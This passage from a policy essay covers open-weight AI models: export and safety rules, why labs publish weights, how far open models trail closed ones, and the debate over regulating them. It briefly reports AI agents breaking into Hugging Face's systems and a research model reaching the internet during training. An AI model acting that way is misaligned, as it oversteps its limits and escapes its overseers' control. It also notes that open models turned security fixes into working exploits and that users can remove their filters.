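The threshold is still a weak point. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which took nearly seven times as much computing by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, which ends its open-source exemption.

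### Why developers publish weights

Chinese companies were publishing model weights before the AI Act could have given them a reason to. Epoch AI's records include open models from Baichuan and Alibaba in 2023, two years before the Act's exemption for open models took effect. Providers that qualify for the exemption must still publish a training summary, but the AI Accountability Lab found one from only a single Chinese provider, so most seem to have ignored that duty.

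These developers mostly cite reputation as their reason for releasing open weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company lost little by publishing its work, and that doing so earned it respect and helped attract talented people. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, one of its engineers wrote that reputation was the main reason, and also mentioned technical help from outside developers.

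Publishing weights also helps a model spread. As the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains, any company with servers can offer a published model to its customers, and competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Outside hosting suits a developer with too few chips to serve the world itself, and it probably also reassures foreign customers who wouldn't send their data to a Chinese company.

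China's registration rule for chatbots does not seem to give DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai another motive to publish weights. The rule applies to whoever offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, so a developer that only published weights could leave registration to others. But all three companies run their own public chatbots and have to register them anyway.

Beijing encourages open AI but hasn't promised to always allow it. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which many people took as settling China's policy, but his next point was the need for security and control (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A later Chinese proposal for export controls raised fears that the government might restrict open releases. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing isn't restricting them now but is making clear that it could.

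American companies mostly keep their strongest models closed. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, then kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, eight months after the EU's duties on general-purpose models began. In August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU's duties began, but had announced the plan that March. According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading American labs don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

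As far as I can tell, none of these companies has cited the AI Act's exemption as a reason for publishing weights. They might not disclose such a motive, but the timing doesn't suggest one either.

Rules may well have discouraged open release more than they encouraged it. A provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk has to reduce that risk but can't monitor users or block their requests, which are the easiest ways to do it. Privacy law led Meta to exclude Europeans from its multimodal Llama models. But there is little evidence that safety law kept any particular model closed. When Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, he cited the dangers of superintelligence.

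Open models do get lighter treatment in one case. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but apparently doesn't cover open ones. A developer that dislikes the framework can decline to take part and still keep its weights private.

### Do customers switch when closed models refuse them?

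As with Chinese models in general, low prices are a strong reason to switch to open-weight models regardless of safety rules. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. If a safety rule raised Claude's price by 1 per cent, Claude would cost about 45.1 times as much as DeepSeek instead of 44.6 times.

Open-weight models already had many users before the American restrictions of 2026. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads there in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, reported that open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic by late 2025, though its customers like to try different models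 and so may not be typical. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated that open models' share of business use fell from 19 to 11 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

Any rise in the use of open models in 2026 could be due to American restrictions or to the quality of new open models, because both arrived in roughly the same months. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and the White House later restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, called the previous two months a breakout period for open models. They credited the quality of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they considered capable of many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

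Separating the two would require weekly figures on open-model use in countries that lost access to Fable and in countries that kept it. If restrictions drive people to open weights, use should have grown faster in the countries that lost access, and that growth should have slowed when the White House eased its limits. Even then, some customers who lost Fable probably bought another closed model.

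Switching also matters less for development when customers download free weights, because the developer gains users but no money for its next training run. Displaced use is a separate problem, and its danger depends on who switches. A company that changes models to save money is usually harmless. People who switch because a closed model refused them are more likely to want something dangerous, although they also include security staff who need help analysing an attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web.

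An attacker who turns to an open-weight model has still lost something, because the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one between January and late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When they required the open model's score to be higher outright, the average rose to six months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

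Others have measured particular models. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different general index made by the company Artificial Analysis. In July 2026, AISI tested hacking ability on short tasks and in long simulated attacks on a company network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later study of cyber ability.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
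| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI puts open models' lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns against drawing conclusions from this about other abilities. The test results would be the same whether open models were two months or two years behind in biology.

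The estimates of the gap in general ability between open and closed models are probably too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve public scores, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. That would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight, which is what CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

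Open models can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable, if the leaders have just made a big advance. When yaroslavvb collected his data in June, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, but the newest closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has measured in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it says its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will make similar jumps. Kimi K3 hadn't matched them when AISI and CAISI tested it.

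### What a few months are worth

Suppose a closed model becomes able to do something dangerous in January and an open-weight model catches up in July. A rule that makes the closed model's developer block the dangerous use protects the public for about six months. After that, criminals can download the open-weight model instead, so the protection is temporary unless the rule also covers open release.

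The months before open-weight models match a closed model are useful if defenders can prepare. A duty to test could leave defenders less time if it kept the closed model from them too. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind and the tests take two months. If open-weight developers progress independently, defenders have the closed model to themselves for four months instead of six. If those developers learn by distilling closed models, the tests delay them too, and defenders still have six months. Letting defenders use the model during the tests avoids the problem in both cases, and Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview worked much like that.

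Open models can already do damage in cyberattacks. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. Software companies can respond by sending out fixes sooner, but regulators can't withdraw GLM-5.3 now that its weights are public.

### Should the law cover open weights?

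Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, made an influential case against restricting access to AI models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying to proposals to license the development of powerful models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that is impossible to misuse. He concluded that developers can make a model safe only by keeping people from using it directly and offering them a restricted service instead.

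Howard considered this dangerous because people inside the company still have the full model, which is much more powerful than the service. They can use it to build better models faster, so their lead grows. Everyone else who wants power then has a reason to steal the weights, join the company or take over the agency that grants the licences. He thought this imbalance could destroy society if AI became powerful enough. He preferred to regulate harmful uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and let many people use open models to find and counter threats.

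Some of this looks prescient, since in 2026 a company and a government decided who could use the most capable hacking model, and most of the world could not. But Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful because models do nothing until someone uses them. That is hard to defend after OpenAI's research model reached the internet during training. He could reply that running a model in training counts as use, but then a rule about use would have to apply inside the laboratory, which he wanted to avoid.

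Howard's argument is also strongest against licensing, which neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the leading models, so the imbalance he feared hasn't yet become extreme. He could fairly say that this is because governments didn't follow the advice he criticised.

The dispute returned in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the performance of American models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter asking the American government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign.

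Replying for Anthropic, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said Anthropic had never wanted to ban open-weight models as a category. He thought forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do little for safety, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. Instead, he wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities.

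Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. The Next Web covers the same debate about hacking. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

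Most of the participants have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models would benefit from more scrutiny of open ones, and that David Sacks sees a risk that rules will entrench those companies. Nvidia, meanwhile, sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model.

If every model had to take the same tests, failing would have very different consequences for closed and open-weight developers. If a closed model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, its developer can add filters and release it. Users can remove filters from an open-weight model, so failing may amount to a ban on publishing it. Supporters of openness have reason to object to that. Supporters of testing can answer that the unequal effect reflects a real difference in danger, which I find convincing for biological weapons and less so for abilities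 that defenders need as much as attackers do. Research on training models in modules, which Amodei mentions, might narrow that difference by making open weights safer.

Critics have other objections to restricting publication. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk at present is that government will favour one kind of AI over another, to the detriment of innovation and liberty. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether American law treats model weights as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections in case it does.

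The Manhattan Institute would use regulation to produce more open models. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The institute proposes giving them this protection if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Customers who now choose Chinese models would then have American alternatives that had been independently tested. The institute admits that the range of models good enough to compete and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

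An American testing law wouldn't by itself stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help only if they apply before publication. Amodei favours controls on chips partly for this reason. He also accepts that tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree to them. He thinks China might agree, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too.
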